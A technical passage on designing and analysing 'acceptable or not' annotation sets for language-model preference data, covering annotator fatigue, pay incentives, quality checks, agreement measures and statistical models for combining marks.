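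Researchers can check this by shuffling the responses separately for each annotator and comparing acceptance rates by position. Shuffling makes the responses in each position equally good on average, so if annotators accept 80% of the responses shown first and 65% of those shown fourth, they are probably tiring or skimming. Shuffling also stops the problem from favouring any one response, although approval shares will still be too low overall. A yes/no layout may not be enough to prevent the problem. When Pew asked about personal traits using a checklist, people were 14.4 percentage points more likely to pick a trait when it was listed first than when it was listed last, and the effect vanished with a yes/no layout. But when Pew asked about unpleasant family experiences, the effect was about 6.5 points in both layouts.

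Annotators can tire over a whole session too. Kern and colleagues had some annotators judge up to 50 tweets for hate speech and then the same tweets for offensive language, while others did the reverse. Annotators used each label less often when it came second, possibly because of fatigue. The order of the slates therefore needs shuffling as well.

The other responses in the slate may also move the annotator's threshold. "It depends on the egg" looks weak beside a full answer, but it might seem acceptable beside three dangerous ones. None of the human experiments covered here tests this directly. The nearest evidence is from *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), in which seven language models labelled the same 3,000 tweets, either one at a time or in groups of six. Grouping lowered the share of tweets labelled offensive by an average of 5.9 percentage points.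 It lowered the share labelled hate speech in four models and raised it in three.

People may react less strongly than language models. Reiter and colleagues found that human results varied about half as much as model results across the five layouts that Kern and colleagues had tested on people, though none of those layouts tested grouping. The groups of six were also random, so the experiment shows that grouping matters but not whether a tweet looks worse when grouped with good ones.

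A developer can test whether acceptance marks are partly comparisons by placing the same response in two slates for the same prompt, one with strong alternatives and one with weak ones, and showing each slate to different annotators. If the marks are partly comparisons, the response's acceptance rate should differ between the slates. With 100 annotators per slate, a fall from 70% to 60% is only about 1.5 standard errors and could easily be chance, but with 400 per slate it is about three standard errors. If the effect is large, annotators can judge each response on its own screen before seeing the next, although they will still remember the earlier ones.

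### Empty sets and reference examples

On a checklist, an annotator who rejects every response leaves the same blank record as one who skips the slate. A "none of these is acceptable" box separates the two, but only if people use it. Pew's checklists had such a box, and 1% of respondents ticked it for either question. Yet only 36% ticked even the most common experience on the personal list, so many people with nothing to report probably left the whole list blank. The interface should not advance until the annotator has marked a response or ticked the box. If annotators instead answer yes or no for each response, the box is unnecessary, because four answers of "not acceptable" record an empty set.

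Reference examples can help annotators apply a similar threshold, and the useful ones fall just above or just below it. For the egg prompt, a policy might accept "About ten minutes" because it answers the question, and reject "It depends on the egg" because it gives no time. Annotators would learn very little from an excellent answer and a terrible one, since they would have sorted those correctly anyway. Kern and colleagues let annotators reopen the definitions whenever they liked, which is easy to copy and may slow any drift in annotators' standards.

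Worked examples are suitable when annotators are applying a written policy. If the developer wants annotators' own standards, calibrating them with examples defeats the purpose, and Coyne considers it incompatible with treating them as an authority. Annotators may also copy superficial features of the examples. If both acceptable examples are long, for instance, annotators may start rejecting short responses. A developer can detect this by checking whether acceptance changes with length after the examples are added.

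### Asking for a preference as well

A developer can let an annotator star her favourite among the responses she accepts. Decisive Team's *Acceptance Voting*, a blog post about an app for group decisions, gives the instruction "Check all options you would accept. Star options you prefer." The app used to tell people to check the options they "approve", but its makers changed the word because critics of approval voting say that voters find it confusing. They ran no experiment, but "accept" seems less likely than "approve" to suggest enthusiasm.

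For model training, one star is easier to interpret than several. If an annotator accepts $m$ of $k$ responses, with $m$ at least one, and stars one of them, she orders

$$m(k-m) + (m-1)$$

pairs, because the starred response also beats the other accepted ones. In a slate of four, accepting two or three responses now gives five ordered pairs out of six, and accepting all four gives three pairs instead of none. She needs a "no favourite" button too, or the star becomes a coin flip whenever she likes two responses equally.

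An annotator who is also asked to star her favourite response may start marking only that one as acceptable. If this happens, the number of sets with exactly one mark will jump after the star appears. Extra questions can change answers in unexpected ways. When Reiter and colleagues asked language models to state their confidence, the share of tweets labelled offensive rose by 2.3 points. Collecting the acceptability answers before revealing the star is therefore safer.

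Another mixed format shows annotators a pair of responses but doesn't require them to pick one. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) used this format to compare its multilingual model with others. Annotators could choose either response, "Both good", "Both bad", or "Incomprehensible prompt". The instructions told them to use the tie labels "sparingly, only if you really can't decide".

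This layout has four answers about the responses, as does an acceptability set for two responses, but the answers mean different things. The table shows the answers of the annotator who ranks the egg responses A, B, C, D and accepts only A and B, assuming she calls a tie only when she can't decide.

| Pair | Which is better? | Which are acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| A (ten minutes, then cold water) and B ("About ten minutes") | A | Both |
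| B and C ("It depends on the egg") | B | Only B |
| C and D ("Three minutes") | C | Neither |

The annotator names a winner all three times, even when she would accept neither response. *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) studied people who used AI systems to assess outputs. One participant said that the order of a set of bad outputs is "essentially irrelevant" to judging the model.

The Aya instructions also told annotators to choose "Both bad" if neither response could fulfil the task, which is confusing because an annotator who thinks that C and D both fail but that C is less bad could follow either rule. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of models in several languages, told annotators to pick the better of two good responses. It offered a single "Both are equal" option, mainly for pairs that were both garbage or that the annotator couldn't analyse, so a tie usually means that both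 responses were bad. The guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) list "Tie" and "Both Fail" separately, which keeps failures out of the ties.

Discouraging ties can also make annotators guess. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Across closely matched pairs of models, the median tie rate was 21.1%, and ties were less common when one model was clearly ahead. Many ties therefore seem to be honest judgments that two answers are about equally good. If annotators hardly ever call a tie, even on near-identical responses, they are probably guessing because of the instruction.

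Asking both questions avoids the confusion. An annotator first decides whether each response in a pair is acceptable and then says which she prefers, if either. That gives eight consistent combinations, or at most three bits, compared with two for either layout alone. Some answers also expose mistakes, such as accepting only A but preferring B. *Command A* (2025) describes a similar procedure for comparing models, in which annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 and then chose one or declared a tie. A researcher could turn those scores into acceptability marks by counting 3 and above as acceptable, but the researcher would be setting the threshold instead of the annotator.

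### A sample instruction

The instruction below is for a developer who wants to know what annotators would accept for themselves. A developer enforcing a policy would replace the question with "Does this response follow the policy below?", add examples of responses that do and don't follow it, and delete the sentence about the annotator's own standard. In both cases, the interface should shuffle the responses and hide the second step until the annotator has finished the first.

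> You will see a request and four responses to it. Read them all before you answer. First, imagine that you made this request, and mark each response "Acceptable" or "Not acceptable". A response is acceptable if you could use it as it stands, without asking again or correcting a mistake. It doesn't have to be perfect or the best of the four. Judge each response separately. You may accept all, some or none. Use your own standard, and don't try to guess what we or other people would choose. If you don't know enough to judge a response, choose "Can't judge". If you can't understand the request, choose "Unclear request" and go to the next one. Then, if you accepted two or more responses, star the one you like best, or choose "No favourite" if you like them equally. Don't change your earlier answers because of your favourite, since a response you like less can still be acceptable.

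## Costs, annotator effort and pay

Annotators spend most of their time reading, so the cost of a format depends mainly on how many times they have to read each response. Suppose an annotator is given a slate of four 200-word responses and takes 50 seconds to read each one (240 words a minute) and 5 seconds to make each decision. These assumptions leave out the time she spends on the prompt.

Suppose an annotator takes 50 seconds to read a response and 5 seconds to make a decision. Judging the acceptability of four responses on one screen takes her 4 × 50 + 4 × 5 = 220 seconds. If she sees the same four responses as six separate pairs, she reads two responses for every decision, which takes 6 × (50 + 50 + 5) = 630 seconds. The acceptability set appears almost three times as fast.

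That comparison is unfair because it puts all four responses on one screen only for the acceptability set. If she ranks them on one screen, she also reads each response once, and sorting four items takes at most five comparisons, for a total of 4 × 50 + 5 × 5 = 225 seconds. Almost all of the saving comes from reading each response once instead of three times, which ranking also does. She may reread responses when the choice is close, but even at 15 seconds per comparison the ranking takes only 275 seconds.

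The table also shows the cost at $12 an hour. That is about the £9 an hour that people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, earned for labeling TikTok comments in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026).

| Format | Time | Pairs put in order | Seconds per ordered pair | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate pairs | 630 s | 6 | 105 | $2.10 |
| Full ranking on one screen | 225 s | 6 | 38 | $0.75 |
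| Acceptability set, two accepted | 220 s | 4 | 55 | $0.73 |
| Acceptability set, one or three accepted | 220 s | 3 | 73 | $0.73 |
| Acceptability set with a starred favourite, two or three accepted | 225 s | 5 | 45 | $0.75 |

On these assumptions, ranking is the cheapest way to put pairs in order. It would have to take 330 seconds, or 26 seconds per comparison, before it cost as much per ordered pair as a set with two accepted responses. So the reason to collect acceptability sets is to learn which responses are good enough, and saving money is a weak argument for them. (Simulations of judge validation do suggest that response sets may need fewer ratings per item.)

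Counting pairs also overstates the value of every format that takes several pairs from one slate, because those pairs share a prompt and often some of the same responses. In 630 seconds, a developer could instead collect one pair from each of six prompts and train on more varied requests.

The saving shrinks when responses are short. If reading a response takes $r$ seconds and a decision takes $d$, six separate pairs take

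$$\frac{6(2r+d)}{4(r+d)}$$

times as long as an acceptability set. This ratio is close to 3 when reading takes nearly all the time and close to 1.5 when deciding does. For answers of about ten words, which take 2.5 seconds to read, it is 2. The estimate of 630 seconds also assumes that the annotator reads every pair afresh. That is realistic if the pairs go to different people, but someone who sees all six in a row will start to skim.

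### Measured annotation times

The assumption that reading takes most of an annotator's time has some support. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a deliberately difficult query. When they also highlighted the passages they liked and disliked and ticked their reasons, they took 455 seconds, only 9% longer. Adding acceptability marks to a pairwise task should therefore add little time, since the annotator has already read both responses.

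Explaining a judgment aloud takes much longer than making it. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 2,100 judgments of harmlessness and 2,100 of helpfulness, which took an average of 56 and 57 seconds respectively. Spoken explanations afterwards took another four and a half to five minutes per item. The judgment times may be too low because they exclude pauses longer than 30 seconds, when annotators may have been reading without touching the mouse.

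Specialists cost far more than crowdworkers. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers judged legal documents written by a language model. They took a median of 1.92 minutes to pick the better of two documents and 4.73 minutes to score one document against a detailed rubric. The researchers valued the lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on how they had recruited each lawyer, so a comparison cost about $4 or $32 and a rubric score about $10 or $79.

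A rubric asks for many decisions and an acceptability mark is only one, so these figures don't show that comparisons are faster than acceptability marks. The time per comparison is also probably too low for documents a lawyer hasn't read, because each lawyer compared all three pairs from the same three documents and had already read both documents in the last pair. Some of the speed may also come from shortcuts. Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers may have favoured longer documents. They estimate that length accounts for about two-thirds of the lawyers' tendency to pick the better document, but add that longer legal documents may really be better.

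In two studies outside text generation, whether comparing was faster than rating depended on what people were judging. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took 10.7 seconds to compare paintings and 27.3 seconds to rate one. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference for image captions, partly because reading the captions took up much of the roughly ten seconds per judgment. Comparing saves time with paintings because they are quick to look at but hard to put a number on. Long responses are slow to read in any format, so the choice of format probably matters less for them.

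None of these studies timed acceptability marks or one-screen rankings of model responses, so the figure of 5 seconds per decision is still a guess. A developer can measure the actual time by having a few dozen annotators judge the same slates in both formats.

### Why a worker might tick everything

Paying a fixed amount per slate rewards annotators for rushing. At $0.73 per slate, an annotator who takes the full 220 seconds earns $12 an hour, while one who accepts all four responses after 20 seconds earns about $130 an hour. The faster annotator's record looks exactly like that of a lenient annotator who read everything.

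Shah and colleagues designed a payment rule for a related problem in crowdsourcing, where each question has exactly one right answer and the worker ticks every option she thinks could be right. Suppose one worker thinks an animal is a cheetah or a leopard, and another thinks it is a cheetah or a jaguar. If each may pick only one option, they might answer "leopard" and "jaguar", but if each ticks both possibilities, "cheetah" is the only option they share.

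A worker who ticks every option gives no information, but her ticks always include the right answer. A fixed payment doesn't discourage this, and a bonus for including the right answer encourages it, so the payment has to fall with each extra tick.

Shah and colleagues prove that no payment rule can give every worker her highest expected pay for ticking exactly the options she thinks possible. Suppose a question has two options. A worker who is certain of the first should tick it alone, so one correct tick must pay more than two ticks, say $1.00 against $0.99. Another worker gives the second option a 0.5% chance. She thinks it is possible, so she should tick both and collect $0.99. But if a wrong answer pays nothing, ticking only the first pays her $0.995 on average. Reducing the one-cent difference doesn't solve the problem, because another worker could always have an even smaller doubt.

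They get round this with a coarse-belief assumption, under which a worker gives each option either no chance at all or a chance greater than some known number $\rho$. In support, they cite psychological research suggesting that people can distinguish only about seven levels of a quantity. Since a worker with no idea would give each of $B$ options a chance of $1/B$, $\rho$ must be smaller than $1/B$. Setting $\rho$ to 0.2 therefore limits a question to four options.

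The requester (the person paying for the labels) mixes in some gold standard questions, to which she already knows the answers. If a worker ticks the right option in every gold standard question, she receives

$$\text{full bonus} \times (1-\rho)^{\text{number of extra ticks}}$$

on top of her base pay. If the right option is missing from even one of them, the bonus is zero. Only the gold standard questions count, but the worker doesn't know which they are.

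Suppose $\rho$ is 0.2 and there is one gold standard question with four options. A worker believes one option has a 60% chance of being correct and another has a 40% chance. If she ticks both, she is certain to receive 80% of the bonus. If she ticks only the likelier one, she has a 60% chance of the full bonus, so she earns more on average by ticking both. Ticking all four options would pay 0.8³, or about 51%, of the bonus. With five such questions, a worker who ticks every option gets only 0.8¹⁵ of the bonus, which is less than 4%. Under the coarse-belief assumption, no other rule with the same maximum payment makes honest answers pay best while paying so little to a worker who ticks everything.

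The rule still works sensibly when workers' beliefs are more finely graded. A worker who gives two options probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 earns 0.85 on average by ticking only the likelier one and 0.80 by ticking both, so she leaves out the unlikely one. In general, she adds options from the most to the least likely, as long as each new one makes up more than $\rho$ of the total ticked probability, including its own. This assumes she wants the highest average payment. A cautious worker will tick more options to make sure of a bonus, and correcting for that requires knowing how much she dislikes risk.

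Shah and colleagues tested the rule in three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers identified languages from text in one, animals from pictures in another, and textures from pictures in the third. Each experiment had over 200 workers, whom the researchers assigned at random to one of four payment schemes:

- The worker picks one option per question, and each correct answer adds to the bonus.
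- The worker picks one option or skips the question. Each skip reduces the bonus, and a wrong answer removes it.
- The worker ticks as many options as she likes for a fixed bonus.
- The worker ticks as many options as she likes, and the new rule sets the bonus.

Workers ticked two or three options in more than 40% of responses. In all three experiments, the new rule changed the number of ticks, the accuracy of the answers, or both, compared with the fixed bonus ($p < 0.01$). Workers left mostly neutral comments, and none complained about the interface or the rule.

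The results show that payment affects behaviour, but not that the new rule produces better final labels, because Shah and colleagues hadn't yet tested labels that combine several workers' answers. They call the experiments preliminary and warn that workers may need months to understand a new payment scheme, and that the wording or interface may matter a lot. They also say $\rho$ is hard to measure because people's stated probabilities are noisy. The significance test treated every response as independent, but responses from one worker tend to be alike, so the evidence is probably weaker than the $p$-values suggest.

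### Checking annotators without an answer key

This payment rule doesn't work directly for acceptability sets. It needs questions with known right answers, and nobody can prove an annotator wrong about what she would accept for herself. It also treats every extra tick as a sign of doubt, so an annotator who accepted three good responses would have her bonus cut to 64%, which would encourage her to accept fewer.

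Comparing annotators with an expert is often impractical. If 55% of careful people prefer response A, a careful annotator has a 55% chance of picking it and someone flipping a coin has a 50% chance, so it takes many such pairs to tell them apart. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate that on three of four preference datasets a reviewer would have to check 100 to 500 judgments per annotator. Their calculation is optimistic because it assumes the reviewer knows how the whole population would split on each pair. They point out that a company that could afford so much expert time could have the experts do the annotation.

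When annotators apply a written policy, a developer can use responses that clearly follow or clearly break it as gold standard questions. The developer can also pay for each response separately. Suppose each tick deducts 0.5 points from the annotator's score, and a tick on a response that follows the policy earns 1 point. If the annotator thinks a response has probability $p$ of following the policy, ticking it gains her $p - 0.5$ points on average, so she scores best by ticking exactly the responses that she thinks probably comply. Changing the deduction changes how sure she needs to be. Shah and colleagues describe a similar rule for questions with one right answer.

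In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that check items should have nearly certain answers and look like the other items. They tested this with 90 people on Prolific, who each chose the safer response in nine pairs. Two of the nine were check items, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base pay. Half the annotators saw check items that looked like ordinary pairs, while the rest saw the same items with an instruction to select a particular response.

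With ordinary-looking check items, annotators who passed were right on 92.2% of the other pairs, and those who failed were right on 81.1%. With instructed check items, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap was wider with the ordinary-looking items, at 11 percentage points against 7, but with 45 people in each half and seven scored pairs per person, that difference could easily be chance. The other pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show that people who pass are careful on close calls.

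Annotators can also learn to recognise check items if there are only a few, so Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred. They find candidates by picking out pairs on which an existing reward model is very confident. This is quick, but it could reward annotators for agreeing with the model's mistakes, so a person should review the candidates. If annotators are using their own standards, almost the only fair check items are responses that nobody would accept, such as a train timetable in answer to the egg question. These items catch annotators who accept everything, but not those who read only the first line.

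**Repeated items.** Test–retest agreement doesn't require a right answer, so a developer can also use it to check individual annotators. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that an annotator judges a share $\eta$ of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. Guesses match half the time, and careful judgments match with probability $1 - \delta/2$, so the chance that her two answers match is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

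Suppose $\delta$ is 0.1, so that careful judgments match 95% of the time. An annotator who is careful on 95% of pairs gives the same answer to a repeated pair about 93% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% does so 86% of the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues find that checks using repeated pairs often need fewer items than expert checks. Telling those two annotators apart with a 5% chance of error either way still takes about 220 repeated pairs, or more than six hours at 105 seconds each.

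Checking consistency with repeated items can also reward lazy annotators, since someone who always picks the longer response will give the same answer each time. With acceptability marks, even random guesses match more than half the time if the annotator accepts most responses. Someone who accepts 90% of responses at random will give the same mark twice in 82% of cases. A developer should therefore compare each annotator's consistency with the rate expected from random marking at her acceptance rate. Annotators may also remember their earlier answers, and a bonus for consistency gives them a reason to write those answers down.

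The form of the bonus also affects effort. If the bonus depends on a single pass mark and the developer checks many items, an annotator can work just hard enough to stay above the mark. A bonus that rises steadily with the score keeps rewarding extra care. Under the assumptions of Liu, Wang and colleagues, both kinds of bonus approach the ideal contract as the number of checked items grows, but the rising bonus approaches it faster.

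Peer prediction scores annotators by how their answers relate to other people's. The simplest version pays an annotator when she matches a randomly chosen colleague, which is a poor way to collect honest opinions. If 70% of annotators accept a mildly political joke and she doesn't, lying raises her chance of payment from 30% to 70%. Better versions score correlation instead of agreement. An annotator who accepts everything then gains nothing, because her marks don't vary with the responses.

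The guarantees behind these methods depend on strong assumptions. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that honesty usually gives the highest average score only in equilibrium, meaning that each annotator's best choice depends on what the others do. The usual methods also assume that each extra point is worth the same to an annotator, which is false if only the top tenth of scorers receive a bonus. Their method relaxes this second assumption for two-answer questions, so it could suit acceptable/not acceptable marks.

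*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to score language models. It identifies the assumption that all participants start with the same beliefs as the biggest practical barrier, and proves that a large and diverse pool can make up for differences in those beliefs. But the work isn't about paid annotators, and a diverse pool doesn't remove the main problem for acceptability sets, which is that an annotator with unusual standards may look careless even though recording those standards may be the reason for hiring her.

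Check items and repeats are impractical when ordinary users judge responses to their own requests, because the developer doesn't choose the requests. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest showing users one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If careful users would prefer the stronger model 70% of the time, a user who picks it only half the time is probably clicking at random. The method needs a separate estimate of how often careful users would prefer the stronger model. Without one, a user who picks it 60% of the time could be fully attentive to a small difference in quality or mostly inattentive to a large one. The user might also like the weaker model's style.

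A developer could adapt this idea by adding a response from a weaker model to some slates. Across many slates, a careful annotator should accept that model's responses less often than the others, whatever her threshold, unless she accepts or rejects nearly everything. The interface can also record how long she spends on each slate at almost no extra cost. If she spends 20 seconds on a slate of 800 words, she can't have read it all, but spending longer doesn't prove that she did.

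A bonus based on check items is reasonable when annotators are applying a policy. If they are reporting their own standards, a bonus for particular answers gives attentive annotators a reason to misreport what they would accept, so hourly pay is safer, with the checks used only to find people who aren't reading.

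## Combining annotators and measuring uncertainty

If six of ten annotators accept a response, its approval share is 60%. The ten are usually a sample of the people whose views matter to the developer, so the share needs an interval around it. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. For a share $\hat p$ among $n$ annotators, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

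where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Six acceptances out of ten give an interval of 31% to 83%, so ten annotators can't show whether most people would accept the response. Ten out of ten give 72% to 100%, which still leaves room for a quarter of people to reject it. The more familiar formula, the share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would give 100% to 100% here, as if ten people had settled the matter. With 60 acceptances out of 100, the Wilson interval narrows to between 50% and 69%.

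When the same people judge two responses, only those who accept exactly one provide evidence about which response has the higher approval share. Suppose eight of ten people accept response A, and five of those eight are the only people who accept response B. The other three accept only A. If people who accept just one response were equally likely to accept either, all three would choose the same one a quarter of the time, so A's lead of eight to five could easily be chance.

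### Strict and lenient annotators

Approval shares can mislead when different people judge different responses. Suppose half the annotators are lenient and accept responses of a certain quality 90% of the time, while the other half are strict and accept them 40% of the time. Two responses of that quality go to ten annotators each. By chance, one response gets eight lenient and two strict annotators, and the other gets two lenient and eight strict. Their expected approval shares are 80% and 50%, even though they are equally good.

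A simple model can correct for this. It gives each response $y$ a score $s_y$ and each annotator $a$ a threshold $t_a$, and assumes that

$$\log \frac{P(a \text{ accepts } y)}{P(a \text{ rejects } y)} = s_y - t_a$$

The left side is the log-odds of acceptance, which is zero when acceptance and rejection are equally likely. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model with the annotator's threshold in place of a second response. It is also the Rasch model from educational testing, where the two quantities are a student's ability and a question's difficulty.

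In the example, both responses could have a score of 2.2, with thresholds of 0 for the lenient annotators and 2.6 for the strict ones. A researcher fits the model by finding the scores and thresholds that make all the recorded marks most likely. If the annotators' other marks show how strict each one is, the fitted model gives both responses the same score and predicts acceptance rates of 80% and 50% from the two panels. The researcher can then calculate what share of the whole pool would accept each response, which is 65% for both.

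Comparing annotators' thresholds requires some overlap in what they judge. If one group judges only cooking prompts and another judges only legal prompts, the marks don't show which group is stricter. Some annotators have to judge both kinds of prompt, or both groups have to judge some of the same responses. Threshold estimates are also rough when an annotator has made few marks. For someone who accepts about half of the responses she sees, a threshold estimated from 100 marks has a standard error of about 0.2, even if the scores are known exactly. After one slate of four responses, the standard error is about 1, which is the difference between accepting 50% and 73% of responses. Someone who accepts everything has no finite threshold estimate, so researchers usually pull extreme estimates towards the average.

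As with Bradley–Terry scores, only differences matter, so the researcher has to fix a zero point, for example by setting the average threshold to zero. An annotator of average strictness then has an even chance of accepting a response that scores zero. Scores can be compared across prompts, unlike scores from forced choices within each prompt, but only if annotators apply the same threshold to every prompt.

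Scores may not be comparable across prompts. Suppose the average response to a medical question has an approval share of 40%, and the average response to a recipe question has 80%. The medical responses may be worse, or annotators may demand more of medical advice. A researcher could allow for this by adding a term $u_x$ for how demanding people are about prompt $x$, so that the log-odds of approval become $s_y - t_a - u_x$, where $s_y$ is the response's score and $t_a$ is the annotator's threshold. However, adding the same number to $u_x$ and to the score of every response to that prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. Lowering the medical scores by about 1.8 therefore fits the marks exactly as well as raising the medical thresholds by 1.8. More annotators won't distinguish these explanations, so the researcher needs outside information, such as expert scores for some responses to both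 prompts.

This doesn't affect the order of responses within a prompt, which doesn't depend on $u_x$, and a developer who wants to know which prompts leave people dissatisfied can use the approval shares as they are. The marks can also show that one annotator is unusually strict about medicine, because her colleagues judged the same responses, but they can't show whether all the annotators are strict about it.

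A more serious limitation is that the model gives each response one score, so it assumes annotators differ in strictness but not in taste. If that were true and people marked carefully, a strict annotator's set would nearly always fit inside a lenient annotator's set for the same slate. If many pairs of sets cross, meaning that each annotator accepts a response the other rejects, that suggests carelessness or different tastes. If the same annotators' sets keep crossing in the same way, different tastes are the more likely reason, and a single score per response won't capture them.

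### Resampling by annotator

The Wilson interval assumes that the marks are independent. That is reasonable when ten people each judge the same response once, but not when pooling many marks from those ten people. An annotator who is strict about one response in a slate is probably strict about the other three, and about the next slate too.

Suppose ten annotators each judge 20 slates of four responses, which makes 800 marks. Five annotators accept 90% of the responses and five accept 40%, so the overall acceptance rate is 65%. Treating the marks as independent gives an interval of 62% to 68%, which is too narrow because the rate depends mostly on how many of the ten annotators happen to be lenient.

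Resampling by annotator, a form of the bootstrap, takes this into account. It draws ten annotators at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recalculates the acceptance rate from all the marks of those drawn. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results forms the interval, here 50% to 80%. That is about five times as wide as the naive interval, and with so few annotators it is probably still a little too narrow. Spreading the 800 marks over 40 annotators, half of them lenient, would narrow the interval to roughly 57% to 73%.

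The same procedure works for any statistic calculated from the marks. To put an interval on the difference between two models, the researcher recalculates the difference in each resample. If every annotator judged both models, much of the variation in annotators' strictness cancels out. For intervals on the threshold model's scores, she refits that model to each resample. If the result has to hold for new prompts as well as new annotators, she should resample prompts too.

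None of this is possible if the dataset records only one combined label per item. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) report in *Position* that the major public preference datasets either have a single annotator per item or merge the annotators into one consensus label. HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, at first contained only the average of five people's ratings, but its makers later released the individual ratings. Xu and colleagues want the makers of other datasets to release individual labels too, mainly to preserve legitimate disagreement. Another good reason to release them is that they are needed to calculate intervals that reflect the actual uncertainty.

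### Measuring agreement between sets

To measure how well two annotators agree on a slate, a researcher needs a distance between sets. The Jaccard similarity of two sets $S$ and $T$ is the number of responses in both divided by the number in at least one:

$$J = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S \cup T|}$$

The Jaccard distance is $1 - J$. The MASI ("measuring agreement on set-valued items") distance is $1 - JM$, where $M$ is 1 if the sets are identical, ⅔ if one contains the other, ⅓ if they overlap but neither contains the other, and 0 if they share nothing. MASI therefore penalises partly overlapping sets more heavily than nested ones, which is useful here because nested sets may reflect only a difference in strictness.

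Krippendorff's alpha corrects these distances for chance. It is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average distance between two annotators' sets for the same slate, and $D_e$ is the average distance between any two sets in the data, whichever slates they came from. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose two annotators judge three slates, each containing one response from each of four models, A to D:

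| Slate | First annotator accepts | Second annotator accepts | Jaccard distance | MASI distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A and B | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A | A and B | ½ | ⅔ |
| 3 | C | C | 0 | 0 |

The average Jaccard distance within a slate is 0.17. Across all 15 pairs of the six sets, the average is 0.63, so alpha is 1 − 0.17/0.63, or about 0.74. With MASI, the two averages are 0.22 and 0.67, and alpha is 0.67. Because the same marks can give different values of alpha under different distances, a researcher should state which distance she used.

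The calculation makes sense only because A refers to the same model in every slate. If the letters are only positions on the screen, comparing sets from different slates is meaningless, and so is $D_e$. In that case, the simplest solution is to treat each response as a separate item labeled acceptable or not acceptable, and calculate alpha on those labels. Response sets don't have this problem, because Yes and No mean the same thing for every item.

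Jaccard and MASI distances also ignore responses that both annotators reject. When two annotators disagree about exactly one response in a slate of four, the distance therefore depends on how many of the others they both accept. If one annotator accepts nothing and the other accepts only A, the distance is 1, the maximum. If one accepts three responses and the other accepts all four, the Jaccard distance is ¼. Alpha on the individual marks is the better measure when rejections matter as much as acceptances, as they do in training.

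Correcting for chance matters most when annotators accept nearly everything. Suppose two annotators judge 100 responses and each rejects five. If they reject different responses, they still agree on 90 of the 100. If three of their rejections coincide, they agree on 96. Raw agreement is high in both cases, but alpha on the individual marks is −0.05 in the first and 0.58 in the second. In the first case, the annotators agree only because they both accept most responses, not because they share a view of which ones are bad.

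Alpha is unstable here too. One more shared rejection would raise it from 0.58 to 0.79, so it should be reported with its own interval. A low alpha may also mean the model is so good that annotators have very little to reject.

### When counting marks is the best estimate

Whether approval should decide which response is best depends partly on the annotators' task. If they are applying a written policy, there is a right answer, and each annotator's mark is evidence of what it is.

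The simplest case assumes that errors are independent and that each mark is correct with the same probability $p > 1/2$. *Evaluating approval-based multiwinner voting in terms of robustness to noise* (2020) proves that, when choosing a given number of responses, the most-approved ones are then the maximum-likelihood set, meaning the set most likely to have produced the marks. Each mark that contradicts a proposed set multiplies that set's likelihood by $(1-p)/p$, which is less than 1, so the most likely set is the one that the fewest marks contradict. If the number of acceptable responses is unknown, then by the same reasoning the most likely set contains every response that more than half the annotators marked as acceptable.

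Real annotators aren't equally reliable. *Multi-winner Approval Voting Goes Epistemic* (2022) gives each voter two error parameters and finds that the best estimate is a weighted count of approvals. Suppose an annotator accepts good responses with probability $p$ and bad ones with probability $q$. Her tick then deserves a weight of

$$\log \frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

An annotator who accepts 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones has a weight of 3.0. One who accepts 60% and 40% has a weight of 0.8, and one who ticks at random has a weight of 0. The correct answers are usually unknown, so the method estimates them together with the annotators' error rates by choosing the values that make the observed marks most likely.

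Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?*, study workers who must each approve a fixed number of options. They assume that there is a true ranking and that each worker has a noisy version of it in mind, with rankings further from the truth being less likely. Whether counting approvals is the best way to pick an option depends on how one measures the distance between rankings. If the distance is the number of pairs in the wrong order, the most-approved option is always the most likely to be best. With four other measures, options can tie on approvals even when the ballots indicate that one is more likely to be best.

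Suppose five workers approve two options each. Two approve B and C, one approves A and D, one approves A and B, and one approves A and C. A, B and C each have three approvals, but under three of the distance measures, B and C are each more likely than A to be the best option. A simple count misses this difference because it doesn't record which options were approved together.

Simple counting loses little accuracy in practice. Procaccia and Shah used rankings from Mechanical Turk workers, who had ordered four images by number of dots or four sliding-puzzle positions by distance from the solution. They treated each worker's top two options as approved and compared counting with an optimal rule that had learned the workers' error patterns from 90% of the data. The optimal rule identified the best option more often, but by at most 4.5%. Counting therefore seems good enough for most policy tasks,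 although every approval set contained exactly two options, so the experiment couldn't show the effect of differences in strictness.

### When the majority's favourite loses

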